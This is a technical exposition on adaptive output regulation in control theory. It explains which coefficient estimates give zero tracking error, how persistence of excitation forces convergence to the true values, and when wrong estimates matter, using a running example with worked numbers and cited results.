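The Lyapunov proof for the minimum-phase regulator shows that (Ψ̂ − Ψ)η* tends to zero. The formula does not show which estimates satisfy this, but a little algebra turns it into a condition on the estimated model's polynomial that an engineer can check by hand.

### A root at every active frequency

Freeze the estimates at some constant Ψ̂ and write p̂(s) for the characteristic polynomial of M + NΨ̂. In the running example p̂(s) is s⁴ + θ̂₁s² + θ̂₂, and the filter has the polynomial (s + 1)⁴. With constant coefficients the regulator is linear, and eliminating the filter state η from its equations gives

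u = −k · [(s + 1)⁴ / p̂(s)] · e

Substituting this into the plant equation gives the transfer function from the required input r to the error:

−p̂(s) / (s p̂(s) + k(s + 1)⁴)

If the loop is stable, a sinusoid of frequency ω in r leaves no steady-state error exactly when p̂(jω) = 0. Because the loop is linear, this condition applies to each active frequency separately. The zero-error set therefore consists of all estimates whose polynomials have a root at jω for every active frequency ω. The coefficients are real, so −jω is also a root. The other roots can lie anywhere that keeps the loop stable.

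The test agrees with the formula from the proof. For a component of r at frequency ω, (Ψ̂ − Ψ)η* is that component multiplied by −p̂(jω)/(1 + jω)⁴, which is zero when p̂(jω) = 0.

Liu, Chen and Huang call a polynomial a zeroing polynomial of a signal if the signal satisfies the polynomial's differential equation. For example, s² + 1 is a zeroing polynomial of sin t because the second derivative of sin t plus sin t is zero. They require the equation to hold along every trajectory of the exosystem, and the lowest-degree polynomial that meets this requirement in the running example is s⁴ + 5s² + 4. In the run considered here, only the 1 rad/s frequency is active, so s² + 1 is enough. The zero-error set contains the multiples of s² + 1 that have the same degree as the controller's model.

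### The line in the running example

At s = j, s⁴ is 1 and s² is −1, so the condition p̂(j) = 0 becomes

1 − θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ = 0

This is a straight line in the plane of the two coefficients. Every point on it has the form (β + 1, β) for some number β, and its polynomial factors into (s² + 1)(s² + β). The first factor is the same everywhere on the line, while the second depends on β:

| Estimate | Second factor | What the model can generate besides 1 rad/s |
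|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | s² + 4 | a sinusoid at 2 rad/s (the true exosystem) |
| (10, 9) | s² + 9 | a sinusoid at 3 rad/s |
| (2, 1) | s² + 1 | an oscillation at 1 rad/s with growing amplitude |
| (1, 0) | s² | a constant and a steady ramp |
| (0, −1) | s² − 1 | exponential growth and decay |

The model in the last row has real roots at +1 and −1 instead of a second frequency, so on its own it would grow without bound. Inside the loop, however, any growth produces an error, and the feedback term −ke suppresses the growth. The Routh–Hurwitz test shows that the loop is stable for every point on the line with β > 5.83 − 4k. The estimate (0, −1) therefore works for any gain k above 1.71, and with k = 17 the loop is stable along the line down to about β = −62.

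Away from the line, the size of the error depends on the estimates only through the mismatch m = 1 − θ̂₁ + θ̂₂. If the estimates are frozen, the error has amplitude A|m|/√(m² + 16k²), where A is the amplitude of r. For example, the estimates (5, 5) and (0, 0) are 1 and 6.4 units from the true coefficients, but m = 1 for both, so with k = 17 both leave an error of about 1.5 per cent of A. We can therefore judge from the error how far the estimate is from the line, but not how far it is from the true coefficients.

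The model so far has only even powers of s. If the controller adapts all four entries of Ψ̂, the polynomial can have odd powers too, and p̂(j) = 0 imposes two real conditions on four coefficients. The zero-error set is then a plane, made up of the polynomials

(s² + 1)(s² + αs + β)

for any α and β that leave the loop stable. A positive α with a positive β gives a decaying second mode, and a negative α gives a growing one.

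This way of counting applies well beyond the regulator in this example. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, studied model reference adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself until the plant responds like a chosen reference model. They proved that with N unknown coefficients and a reference signal made up of n < N spectral lines, the estimates approach a flat set of dimension N − n. A sinusoid counts as two lines, at ω and −ω, and a constant as one. In the four-coefficient example above, this gives 4 − 2 = 2, the plane. (With only even powers, the lines at +1 and −1 impose the same condition, which is why two coefficients leave a line and not a single point.)

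Boyd and Sastry also point out that the set depends on which frequencies are present but not on their power, while the speed of approach depends on both. So the amplitude A does not appear in the equation of the line. If the 2 rad/s oscillator had any nonzero amplitude, the second condition 16 − 4θ₁ + θ₂ = 0 would apply and the set would shrink to the single point (5, 4).

### Which point on the line

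The simplest way to see how an estimator ends up at a particular wrong answer is to take the plant away. Suppose that a gradient estimator receives r directly. The true model implies that the fourth derivative of r plus θ₁ times its second derivative plus θ₂r is zero. The estimator evaluates the same expression with θ̂₁ and θ̂₂, and changes the two coefficients in the direction that most quickly reduces the square of the result. (A practical estimator would use filtered signals to avoid taking derivatives, but with a single frequency this only changes the step size.) Since r oscillates at 1 rad/s, its second derivative is −r and its fourth is r, so the expression equals mr and the update is

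dθ̂₁/dt = gmr²

dθ̂₂/dt = −gmr²

with g > 0 as the adaptation rate. Whatever one coefficient gains, the other loses, so their sum never changes. The mismatch obeys dm/dt = −2gr²m and decays to zero.

The estimate starts at (0, 0), moves in the direction (1, −1) and stops at (0.5, −0.5), where it meets the line. The prediction error is then zero, but the distance from the true coefficients has only fallen from 6.40 to 6.36. The final model is (s² + 1)(s² − 0.5), which has no second frequency.

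The point (0.5, −0.5) is the closest on the line to the start. Boffi and Slotine (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinear Adaptive Control and Prediction*, prove a general version of this result, assuming the estimate converges to a point that fits the data along the entire trajectory. Their proof uses the fact that all points in the zero-error set give the same predictions on the signals present, so the estimate's squared distance to each of them changes by the same amount. In the example, the squared distance to (5, 4) falls from 41 to 40.5 and the squared distance to (10, 9) from 181 to 180.5. The point in the set that was nearest to the estimate at the start is therefore still nearest at the end, and since the estimate is then in the set itself, it must be at that point.

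Which estimate is nearest depends on the adaptation rates. If the second coefficient adapts four times as fast as the first, the same start leads to (0.2, −0.8). Boffi and Slotine's result also covers other measures of distance, which a designer can choose to favour estimates with particular properties. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) gives the example of a measure that favours sparse estimates, which have many coefficients at zero. Whether such a preference brings the estimate closer to the truth depends on whether the true coefficients have the preferred property. In this example neither true coefficient is zero, so the sparse points on the line, (1, 0) and (0, −1), are both wrong.

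Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, divide coefficient space into an excited subspace, which contains the directions in which the regressor keeps varying, and an unexcited subspace at right angles to it. They illustrate this with the regressor (sin t, −sin t), which has the same direction as the one in the running example. The signals determine the difference θ₁ − θ₂, which is 1, but contain no information about the sum. Their algorithm finds the two subspaces online. Without noise, its estimate becomes correct in the excited subspace and keeps its prior value in the unexcited one. In one simulation, a system with six unknown coefficients receives a single-frequency input, and the algorithm finds two linear constraints on the coefficients. They suggest that a change in such constraints could help detect faults, but they have not investigated this.

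In a closed loop, the estimates need not settle at the nearest point, because the signals contain transients as well as the steady sinusoids. In a simulation by Boyd and Sastry, for example, the plant is 2/(s + 1), the reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the reference signal is constant. The controller has two coefficients, whose correct values are 1.5 and −1. With a constant reference, the steady-state error is zero whenever the controlled plant and the model have the same steady gain, which happens when the coefficients add up to 0.5. Starting from (0, 0), the estimates settle at (0.85, −0.35), although the nearest point on that line is (0.25, 0.25). Starting from (−0.75, 0.75), they settle at (1.25, −0.75). Neither result is correct, but both are closer to the correct values than the nearest-point rule would predict. During the transient, the plant's output differs from the reference, so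 the two coefficients multiply different signals and the data contain information that is missing from the steady state. An engineer cannot count on this improvement, because it depends on how the run starts.

### Whether the estimates settle

The estimates settle at a constant in these simulations, but this needs proof for the regulator connected to its plant. The previous section proved it for the running example, using the Lyapunov functions that (5, 4) and (10, 9) give when k = 17.

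Extending this to a zero-error set of dimension d requires d + 1 points that do not all lie in a flat set of lower dimension, and a gain large enough for each of them. For a fixed k, the proof gives Lyapunov functions only for points on a finite stretch of the line, because the gain it requires grows without limit towards both ends. With k = 17, the stretch runs from about β = 3.6 to β = 11.7. It does not include (0, −1), for which the proof needs a gain above 27.3. The points outside the stretch are not needed, since two points are enough for a line and three for a plane.

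A more direct argument needs only one point. In the running example, the adaptation law gives

d(θ̂₁ + θ̂₂)/dt = γe(η₁ + η₃)

In the steady response, the first and third filter states are −r/4 and r/4, which cancel, so η₁ + η₃ depends only on the transient η̃. The rate of change of θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ is therefore a product of e and components of η̃. A single Lyapunov function shows that e² and ‖η̃‖² have finite integrals over all time, so the absolute value of this rate does too. This means θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ has finite total variation and therefore converges.

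The difference θ̂₁ − θ̂₂ converges for another reason. The formula from the proof, (Ψ̂ − Ψ)η* → 0, becomes mr/4 → 0. The product is small whenever r crosses zero, whatever m is, but r soon moves away from zero while m changes more and more slowly. Hence m must tend to zero, and θ̂₁ − θ̂₂ to 1. Both coefficients therefore converge to a point on the line. The same steps work in any number of dimensions, as long as r is a finite sum of sinusoids, k is large enough for one point of the set, and there is no noise.

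As noted earlier, the vanishing speed of the estimates would not have been enough. Boffi and Slotine illustrate this with the function sin √t, which in the running example gives the path

θ̂(t) = (5 + sin √t, 4 + sin √t)

which stays exactly on the line, slows down towards zero speed and never settles. It is consistent with dΨ̂/dt → 0 and with (Ψ̂ − Ψ)η* → 0. The finite-distance argument rules it out, because the path has infinite length.

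Boyd and Sastry prove only that the distance from the estimates to the set tends to zero, and they warn that the estimates may not converge to any point. They allow a wider class of reference signals, including ones with components that fade too slowly for the integrals above to be finite. When the reference is exactly a finite sum of sinusoids, the finite-distance argument seems to apply to their scheme too, because they cite the result that the squared difference between the signals in the real and ideal loops has a finite integral.

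Noise is a more serious limitation because it can keep the error from dying away. The integral of e² is then infinite, and the estimates can keep drifting along the line. Cao and colleagues note that with noise and too little excitation, the standard recursive least-squares algorithm may not keep its estimates bounded.

### What goes wrong without excitation, and what does not

In the noise-free running example, the estimates converge every time, usually to a wrong value, even though the signals are not persistently exciting. People often summarize textbook results on adaptive control as the rule that estimates do not converge without persistence of excitation, which confuses convergence to some value with convergence to the true one.

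The estimates can also be correct by luck. The gradient estimator preserves the sum of its two coefficients, so it converges to the true values from any start with θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ = 9. From (9, 0), for example, it converges to (5, 4). Cao and colleagues call it well known that persistence of excitation is sufficient but not necessary for the estimation error to vanish. The necessary condition in Boyd and Sastry's title is necessary to guarantee exponential convergence, but a particular run can give the correct result without it.

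The error is zero and the coefficients are constant whether the estimator stops at the correct values, (5, 4), or at (0.5, −0.5). An engineer who sees the estimates level off therefore has no reason to conclude that they are correct.

### Where the freedom comes from

Li and Weiss define a frequency as active only if the exosystem has a mode at that frequency, the exosystem's initial state contains the mode, and the path from the exosystem into the loop transmits the mode. If any of these fails, the frequency imposes no condition on the estimate.

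In the running example, the 2 rad/s oscillator is not excited. With a different initial state, the same exosystem would force the estimate to (5, 4).

A mode can also be fully excited and still be absent from the required input. Suppose that the disturbance passes through a mount with the transfer function (s² + 4)/(s + 1)² on its way to the plant. The mount completely blocks 2 rad/s, and the zero-error set is the same line as before. Li and Weiss note that the standard condition for regulation to be possible does not exclude such cases, because it concerns the path from the control signal to the error. A plant can also add frequencies. In Liu, Chen and Huang's example with a cubic term, an exosystem with the single frequency σ requires the polynomial s⁴ + 10σ²s² + 9σ⁴. For σ = 1 its coefficients are (10, 9), which is the right answer for their plant but a wrong one in the running example.

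If the controller's model has room for more frequencies than the exosystem contains, the estimates that give zero error are not unique, whatever the exosystem's initial state. A model with room for three frequencies, for example, would have three coefficients to estimate. Even with both oscillators running, these coefficients would have to meet only two conditions, so they could still vary along one direction in every run. Liu, Chen and Huang use essentially this argument to show that their convergence theorem needs a model of minimal size. In the same remark, they show that the theorem also needs every frequency the model allows for to have non-zero amplitude.

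Finally, some coefficients are redundant. If the model's leading coefficient were also adjustable, (1, 5, 4) and (2, 10, 8) would describe the same exosystem, since multiplying a differential equation by two does not change its solutions. Boyd and Sastry describe another case, in which the control signal affects the output only through three or more integrations. Their scheme then includes an additional coefficient, which they call inconsequential. It multiplies a signal that dies away, so no reference signal can guarantee that the coefficient converges. In cases like these, a "wrong" value may not mean that the model is wrong about the outside world, so it makes sense to compare two models' polynomials or predictions before comparing their coefficients.

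### A correct partial model and no model

A regulator that settles at (10, 9) has an incorrect model of the exosystem as a whole, but its polynomial contains the factor s² + 1, which exactly models the active part. With k = 17, a frequency of 1.01 rad/s in place of 1 would leave an error of about 0.24 per cent of A.

With the estimates frozen at (10, 9), tripling the disturbance's amplitude or shifting its phase causes only a transient error, because the internal model can generate every sinusoid at 1 rad/s. The model is therefore correct for all these signals, and the controller has not merely stored the one waveform in the run.

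Zha and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems*, prove a related result for plants and exosystems whose coefficients vary with time and depend on unknown constants. If their model class can represent the required input exactly apart from a transient, the error tends to zero and the output of the internal model tends to the required input. They do not assume that excitation is persistent or that the estimates converge, and the constants used in their Lyapunov proof need not be the physical ones. Regulation again guarantees that the controller reproduces the required input, but not that its coefficients describe the system that produced that input.

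All this depends on the error tending to exactly zero. Zha and Zhang also show that high-gain feedback can make the error arbitrarily small even if the internal model does not reproduce the required input, or if the controller has no internal model. In the running example, with k = 17 and the estimates frozen at (0, 0), the error is about 1.5 per cent of A. Plain feedback u = −ke with k = 68, which contains no model of any frequency, gives exactly the same error. Both controllers therefore meet a tolerance of 2 per cent, so meeting it is no evidence that a controller contains a model of the disturbance.

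Zero error is also uninformative when r is zero, because no frequency is active and every estimate that keeps the loop stable is in the zero-error set. How much we can learn about the internal model from a successful run therefore depends on what the controller had to generate.

The coefficients alone do not show which part of a model the run has tested. For example, (10, 9) gives frequencies of 1 and 3 rad/s, but does not show that the first is correct and the second is left over from the starting values. The spectrum of the filter state η does show which frequencies the signals have tested, because η oscillates only at 1 rad/s once the transient has died away.

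## Checking whether the signals force the estimates to be right

The spectrum of η shows which frequencies a run has tested. These frequencies are enough to force every coefficient estimate to its true value if the regressor satisfies persistence of excitation (PE). Convergence then follows from two facts already established in the Lyapunov proof. Without PE, some combination of coefficients has no lasting effect on the signals, so an error in that combination can persist indefinitely.

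### The definition

Cao and colleagues give the usual form. A regressor φ(t) is persistently exciting if there are positive constants T, k_a and k_b such that, for every t ≥ 0,

k_a I ≤ ∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ k_b I, from τ = t to t + T

The integral is a square matrix with one row for each unknown coefficient. The left inequality means that for every unit vector c

∫ (cᵀφ)² dτ ≥ k_a

Here cᵀφ is the component of the regressor φ in the direction c. A small change in the coefficients in that direction changes the model's output in proportion to cᵀφ, so the integral measures how strongly such a change affects the output.

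The window length T must be long enough for the regressor to cover all directions, because at any moment the regressor points in only one. The constant k_a is the level of excitation, the least energy that any direction receives in any window. The upper bound k_b excludes regressors that grow without limit, and Cao and colleagues describe its purpose as mainly technical. The same three constants must work for every t, so a signal that is rich for a minute and then stops is not persistently exciting, however long the window.

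For a model with one unknown frequency, s² + θ₁, a gradient estimator has the single regressor r. With r = sin t and T = π, the integral is π/2 for every t, so the condition holds. For the two-frequency model of the running example, the regressor is (r″, r), which is (−sin t, sin t) when r = sin t. Its component in the direction (1, 1), which is parallel to the zero-error line, is always zero, so the condition fails for every choice of T and k_a.

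To separate excited from unexcited subspaces, Cao and colleagues replace the identity matrix I with a projection onto the excited subspace. This gives a weaker condition, which every periodic regressor satisfies.

### From persistent excitation to correct estimates

The Lyapunov proof showed that the coefficient error Ψ̂ − Ψ changes more and more slowly, and that its product with η* tends to zero. Liu, Chen and Huang prove a lemma for exactly this situation. Let g(t) be a vector whose derivative tends to zero, and let f(t) be bounded and persistently exciting. If gᵀf tends to zero, then so does g. (They write the excitation condition with |cf| in place of its square: for some κ > 0, the average of |cf| over every window of length T₀ is at least κ for every unit row vector c. For bounded signals the two forms are equivalent.)

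The proof is by contradiction. Suppose g does not tend to zero. Then for some δ > 0 there are arbitrarily late times s with ‖g(s)‖ > δ. Choose s so late that g never changes faster than some small rate μ afterwards. Between s and s + T₀, g moves by at most μT₀. If it did not move at all, the excitation condition would make the average of |gᵀf| over this window at least κδ. Allowing for the movement, the average is still at least

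κδ − μT₀F

where F is a bound on ‖f‖. A later s allows a smaller μ, so this average stays above κδ/2 in arbitrarily late windows. But gᵀf tends to zero, and so must its average, which is the contradiction.

The lemma fails without the requirement that g slows down. For example, let f = (cos t, sin t) and g = (−sin t, cos t). Then f is persistently exciting, and gᵀf is always zero because g turns at the same speed as f and stays perpendicular to it, but g never shrinks. Liu, Chen and Huang point out that, unlike earlier results, their lemma does not require g to obey a linear differential equation, so it also covers nonlinear plants. The lemma gives no rate of convergence.

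### The theorem and its two conditions

To use the lemma, we need to know when the regulator's signals are persistently exciting. Liu, Chen and Huang take f to be the vector (r, r′, …) of the required input and its derivatives, with as many entries as the filter has states. A constant invertible matrix converts f into η*, so f is persistently exciting exactly when η* is.

Let the filter have s states. A combination c₁r + c₂r′ + … of the entries of f is zero at all times only if the polynomial

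c₁ + c₂λ + … + c_sλ^(s−1)

has a root at λ = jω and another at λ = −jω for every active frequency ω. A polynomial of degree s − 1 cannot have s roots unless all its coefficients are zero. So if the active frequencies supply s such points, every combination with a unit vector c has positive energy over a period. The energy depends continuously on c, and the unit vectors form a closed and bounded set, so there is a smallest energy, and it is positive. This is the k_a that the definition asks for.

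They prove that the estimates converge to the true coefficients if the internal model has the minimal dimension and every harmonic in the required input has nonzero amplitude. They assume that the exosystem's signals are periodic, but only to simplify the proof. Huang, Liu and Chen returned to the result in *Parameter convergence and minimal internal model with an adaptive output regulation problem* (*Automatica*, 2009).

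The two conditions exclude different situations. "Minimal" refers to everything the exosystem could generate from any initial state, whereas the condition on amplitudes concerns the present run. In the running example, the exosystem contains two oscillators, so a model with four states is minimal. But the 2 rad/s oscillator is at rest, so a polynomial of degree at most three need only vanish at ±j. The coefficients c = (1, 0, 1, 0) achieve this, since r + r″ = 0 for every sinusoid at 1 rad/s. If the idle oscillator is removed from the exosystem, no amplitude is zero, but a model with four states is larger than minimal and r + r″ still vanishes. Together, the two conditions amount to exact modelling, with as many active frequencies as the model allows for.

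Liu, Chen and Huang tested the theorem on their plant with the cubic term, which turns one exosystem frequency into two active ones, enough for a model with four states. The output had to follow a sinusoid of amplitude 1 at σ = 0.2 rad/s, so the internal model had to generate components of amplitude 0.88 at 0.2 rad/s and 0.25 at 0.6 rad/s. All four coefficient estimates started at zero. After 1,500 seconds, about 48 periods of the reference, they were 1.766, 1.569, 0.062 and −0.392, matching the true values to three decimals.

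### Counting frequencies

For the regulators considered here, the result means that the required input must contain one active frequency for each frequency the model allows for.

| Active frequencies | Model | Where the estimates can end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | s² + θ₁ | only at θ₁ = 1 |
| 1 rad/s | s⁴ + θ₁s² + θ₂ | anywhere on a line |
| 1 and 2 rad/s | s⁴ + θ₁s² + θ₂ | only at (5, 4) |
| 1 and 2 rad/s | s⁶ + θ₁s⁴ + θ₂s² + θ₃ | anywhere on a line |

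Adding odd powers of s to the model doubles both the number of coefficients and the number of conditions, so the number of frequencies needed to determine the coefficients stays the same. This count applies to the frequencies in the input required for regulation, after the plant has added or blocked some.

Boyd and Sastry derive the corresponding count for model reference adaptive control. They show that the regressor φ is persistently exciting exactly when the long-run average of φφᵀ is positive definite. Each spectral line in the reference signal contributes a matrix of rank one to this average, so the average is singular if there are fewer lines than unknown coefficients. If there are at least as many, a polynomial argument like the one above shows that the average is positive definite, provided the numerator and denominator of the plant's transfer function have no common factor. A reference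 with a continuous spectrum contains infinitely many frequencies and is rich enough for any number of coefficients.

With too few spectral lines, the product of the averaged matrix and the coefficient error still tends to zero, which gives the flat set described in the previous section. The proof uses only two properties, which Boyd and Sastry call "nearly universal properties of adaptive systems". The lemma of Liu, Chen and Huang uses the same two.

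In Boyd and Sastry's simulations with two unknown coefficients, a constant reference supplied one spectral line and led to wrong estimates. When they replaced it with 4 sin 1.5t, which supplies two lines, the estimates converged to the correct values of 1.5 and −1. They consider signals with too few lines "very special", which is fair for a tracking system whose operator can choose the reference. In regulation such signals are normal, because the exosystem determines the signal and often produces a constant load or the hum of one machine.

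### Three regimes

Marino and Tomei build the comparison between the model's frequencies and the active ones into their definition of the regulator problem. Their 2008 controller has to keep all signals bounded whichever number is larger, but the guarantees differ:

| | Tracking error | Regressor | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-modelled | falls exponentially to a residual level | persistently exciting | bounded, with no correct value to reach |
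| Exactly modelled | tends to zero exponentially | persistently exciting | converge exponentially to the truth |
| Over-modelled | tends to zero, with no guaranteed rate | not persistently exciting | bounded, possibly wrong |

The exponential rate comes from the extra Lyapunov term mentioned earlier. To construct it, Marino and Tomei define a matrix Q by

dQ/dt = −Q + μμᵀ

where μ is the part of the regressor that the required input drives. Q is a fading record of the directions in which μ has recently pointed. Persistence of excitation keeps it above a fixed positive multiple of the identity. The extra term consists mainly of the squared length of Q times the coefficient error. Because Q stays away from singular, this term is large whenever any coefficient is far from its true value, and its decay forces the whole coefficient error down. In the over-modelled case Q loses its lower bound,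 and errors in some directions barely affect the term.

The under-modelled case shows that persistence of excitation does not guarantee a correct model. Let r = sin t + sin 2t, and give the estimator the model s² + θ₁, which can represent only one frequency. The regressor r is persistently exciting, so the signals determine the estimate uniquely, but no value of θ₁ gives a correct model. With slow adaptation, the gradient estimator settles close to θ₁ = 2.5, the value that minimises the average of (r″ + θ₁r)². This corresponds to a frequency of 1.58 rad/s, which is not present anywhere in the system.

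Marino and Tomei's simulation, described earlier, tests one controller in all three regimes. At 50 seconds the weaker of two disturbance components stops, which ends the under-modelled phase. At 100 seconds the reference becomes zero, and the over-modelled phase begins.

The order of the phases affects how to interpret the final estimates. The controller starts the last phase with the coefficient estimates it reached in the second, when the signals were forcing them towards the true values. If the estimates are correct at the end of the run, that is because of the second phase. The last phase can at most preserve them, and it may not. When the reference stops, the error briefly rises, and the adaptation law can respond by moving the estimates along the zero-error set, where nothing would bring them back.

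In *An adaptive learning regulator for uncertain minimum phase systems*, Marino and Tomei (2011) extended the three guarantees to the control input, which converges to the required input even when the exosystem is over-modelled.

### A matter of degree

The count gives a yes or a no, and it treats a component of amplitude 0.001 like one of amplitude 1. The time that identification takes depends on amplitude, however. Suppose that the idle oscillator in the running example is not quite at rest and that

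r = sin t + ε sin 2t

For every ε other than zero the regressor (r″, r) is persistently exciting, and the gradient estimator converges to (5, 4). Its coefficient error θ̃ obeys

dθ̃/dt = −γφφᵀθ̃

with adaptation rate γ. If adaptation is slow compared with the sinusoids, one can replace φφᵀ by its long-run average, a step known as averaging. The averages of r″², r″r and r² are ½ + 8ε², −½ − 2ε² and ½ + ½ε². The averaged matrix therefore has trace 1 + 8.5ε² and determinant 9ε²/4. Its two eigenvalues, multiplied by γ, are the rates at which the error decays in two perpendicular directions. For γ = 0.1 the time constants, meaning the times in which the error falls by 63 per cent, are:

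| ε | Fast direction | Slow direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4 s | 473 s |
| 0.01 | 10 s | 44,470 s |
| 0 | 10 s | infinite |

For small ε the slow time constant is close to 4/(9γε²), so halving the weak component quadruples the time constant. The fast direction leads towards the old zero-error line, and the slow direction runs almost exactly along it. With ε = 0.01, an estimate that starts at (0, 0) arrives near (0.5, −0.5) in under a minute. It then moves slowly along the line, reaching about (0.85, −0.15) after an hour and about (4.4, 3.4) after a day.

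The tracking error hardly shows that the estimates are wrong. With the estimates frozen at (0.5, −0.5) and k = 17, the regulator would leave a tracking error at 2 rad/s with an amplitude of about 0.03 per cent of the main disturbance's. Over a ten-minute run, the error would look negligible and the two estimated coefficients would look almost constant, even though both were badly wrong.

The imbalance is worse in the regulator, because its stable filter attenuates signals at 2 rad/s more than those at 1 rad/s. At ε = 0.1, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 50 for the plain gradient estimator, and by about 1,700 when the same averaging is applied to the regulator near the true coefficients. With k = 17 and γ = 0.1, the regulator's time constants would be 45 minutes and 55 days. A designer would choose a much larger γ, but this shortens both times in the same proportion as long as adaptation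 stays slow enough for averaging to apply.

Like weak components, closely spaced frequencies can slow convergence, because they are hard to separate. If r contains two sinusoids of equal amplitude at 1 and 1.1 rad/s, the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix differ by a factor of about 450, compared with 38 for frequencies of 1 and 2 rad/s.

In the cubic plant of Liu, Chen and Huang, a change of operating conditions can easily weaken the excitation, because the third harmonic is proportional to the cube of the reference's amplitude. At amplitude 1 it is 28 per cent as large as the fundamental, but at amplitude 0.1 it is only 0.6 per cent as large. The theorem guarantees convergence in both cases, since neither amplitude is zero, but Liu, Chen and Huang's figure of 1,500 seconds applies only to amplitude 1.

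Knowing the constants in the definition of PE does not help much with predicting the time. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, prove that the squared coefficient error of a gradient estimator shrinks in every window at least by the factor

1 − 2α²/(U²T(1 + U²T)²)

where α is the lower excitation constant, U is a bound on the regressor's length, and both include the adaptation rate. For the example with ε = 0.1 and a window of one period, this guarantees a time constant of about 350,000 seconds, or four days. Averaging gives 473 seconds. The bound does show that making the regressor larger is no remedy if the extra energy goes into a direction that already has plenty, since U then grows and α does not.

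The level of excitation is also hard to know in advance. *Power-based control of output oscillations with online estimation of biased harmonics* (2025) recalls that, for estimators of the frequencies in an oscillating output, the adaptation gains that give the fastest convergence depend on the excitation level, which the designer may be unable to determine before the experiment.

Other ways of estimating frequencies also need more time for weak components. The Fourier procedure of Li and Weiss needs no lower limit on amplitudes, but it ignores peaks below a threshold to guard against noise. As the blocks of data grow, the threshold falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of their length, so detecting a component a tenth as large may require blocks 10,000 times as long.

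The estimates can converge even if excitation fades with time, provided it does not become too uneven across directions. *On the Fundamental Limit of the Stochastic Gradient Identification Algorithm* (2025) reviews results that use the condition number of the accumulated matrix Σφφᵀ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Guo proved in 1993 that the estimates converge if this ratio grows no faster than the cube root of the logarithm of the regressor's total energy. The algorithm fails in some examples where the ratio grows faster than the logarithm itself. The convergence rate guaranteed under Guo's condition is only a power of the logarithm, which is far too slow for most engineering purposes.

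### A rich reference does not guarantee a rich regressor

The calculations with r and η* concern signals that the controller cannot affect. But the adaptation law uses η, and the filter that produces η receives the control signal u, which depends on the estimates. A bad estimate can therefore weaken the regressor used to correct it.

Jenkins and colleagues analyse this effect in the smallest possible case, a first-order plant with one unknown coefficient θ and a constant reference. One spectral line is enough for one coefficient, so the count promises convergence. With simple numbers the plant is

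dx/dt = −x − θx + u

and the control law is u = θ̂x + 1. The reference model settles at 1, and the estimate follows dθ̂/dt = −x(x − 1). The regressor is the plant's own state x.

Suppose that θ̂ is too low by an amount N. The loop becomes dx/dt = −(1 + N)x + 1, and x settles near 1/(1 + N). If N is large, the wrong estimate acts as strong feedback that holds x close to zero, and since x multiplies the error in the adaptation law, learning almost stops. Putting the settled value of x into that law gives

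dN/dt = −N/(1 + N)²

An initial error of 10 takes about 48 seconds to halve. An initial error of 100 takes about 3,850 seconds.

If the system were exponentially stable with one rate for all starting points, the time needed to reduce an error to a given fraction of its initial size would have an upper bound that does not depend on the starting point. Jenkins and colleagues prove that no such bound exists here. The estimates converge from every starting point, but the regressor takes longer to collect a given amount of energy when the initial error is larger. They call this property weak persistent excitation. They credit Boyd and Sastry with carefully claiming only exponential convergence, and complain that later authors turned this into exponential stability "countless times". The difference matters in practice because engineers use exponential stability to argue that a system will tolerate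 noise and modelling errors.

The same caution applies to the minimum-phase regulator. Its filter state η approaches η*, but the Lyapunov proof bounds the accumulated difference between them only by a multiple of V(0), which grows with the initial coefficient error. If the exosystem excites every frequency in the model, the regressor therefore becomes rich eventually, but the bound gives no single time by which this happens for all initial conditions.

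Since the controller stores η, an engineer can test the regressor directly by integrating ηηᵀ over a sliding window several periods long and tracking the smallest eigenvalue of the result. (If some entries of Ψ̂ are fixed, the matrix should include only the filter states that multiply adjustable entries.) Some controllers already compute something similar. At each update, the identifier of Liu, Wang and Yi multiplies a stored matrix by a factor below one and then adds the newest data. In the running example, the smallest eigenvalue would fall to zero once the transient had died away, showing that the engineer could not confirm both coefficients from that run. Noise complicates the test because it raises the smallest eigenvalue without adding information about the exosystem.

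A good result in this test must be considered together with the tracking error. In the example with θ₁ = 2.5, the regressor passes the test although the model is wrong, but a regulator using that model could not bring its error to zero. With the two-frequency model and one active sinusoid, the error vanishes but the regressor fails the test. The lemma of Liu, Chen and Huang requires both a vanishing product and a persistently exciting signal to rule out a wrong estimate.

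## Deciding whether wrong estimates matter

A regulator whose regressor fails the excitation test can hold its error at zero for years even though its coefficient estimates are wrong. The wrong estimates start to matter if the disturbance changes, if the objective depends on coefficients that the data don't determine, or if noise keeps moving the estimates. An engineer can check each of these conditions separately.

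### Will the signals change?

Take the estimate (0.5, −0.5), which a gradient estimator reaches from (0, 0) while only 1 rad/s is active. Now let the idle oscillator start, so that the required input gains a component at 2 rad/s as strong as the one at 1 rad/s. At s = 2j the true polynomial gives 16 − 20 + 4 = 0, while the estimated one gives

16 − 2 − 0.5 = 13.5

so the error returns. If someone has frozen the coefficients and k = 17, the error at 2 rad/s has an amplitude of 3.4 per cent of the new component's, and it lasts as long as the disturbance does.

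Plain feedback with the same gain and no internal model would leave an error of 5.8 per cent, so here the wrong model is still better than none. This is partly luck, because on the zero-error line the estimated polynomial at 2j equals 12 − 3β, which grows in magnitude as β moves away from its true value of 4. The estimate (17, 16), with frequencies of 1 and 4 rad/s, leaves 7.3 per cent, which is worse than no model. Before the change, all of these estimates gave zero error.

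A regulator that is still adapting has only a transient error, and its model is correct once its estimates converge to (5, 4). With unit amplitudes and an adaptation rate of γ = 10, averaging gives time constants of about 23 seconds and 9 minutes. The estimates do not move there directly, because the quickest way to reduce 16 − 4θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ is to raise θ̂₁ by four units for every unit by which θ̂₂ falls. This takes them off the old zero-error line, to somewhere near (0.9, −0.85), so for several minutes the regulator also has an error of up to about 1 per cent at 1 rad/s, a frequency it had been cancelling perfectly.

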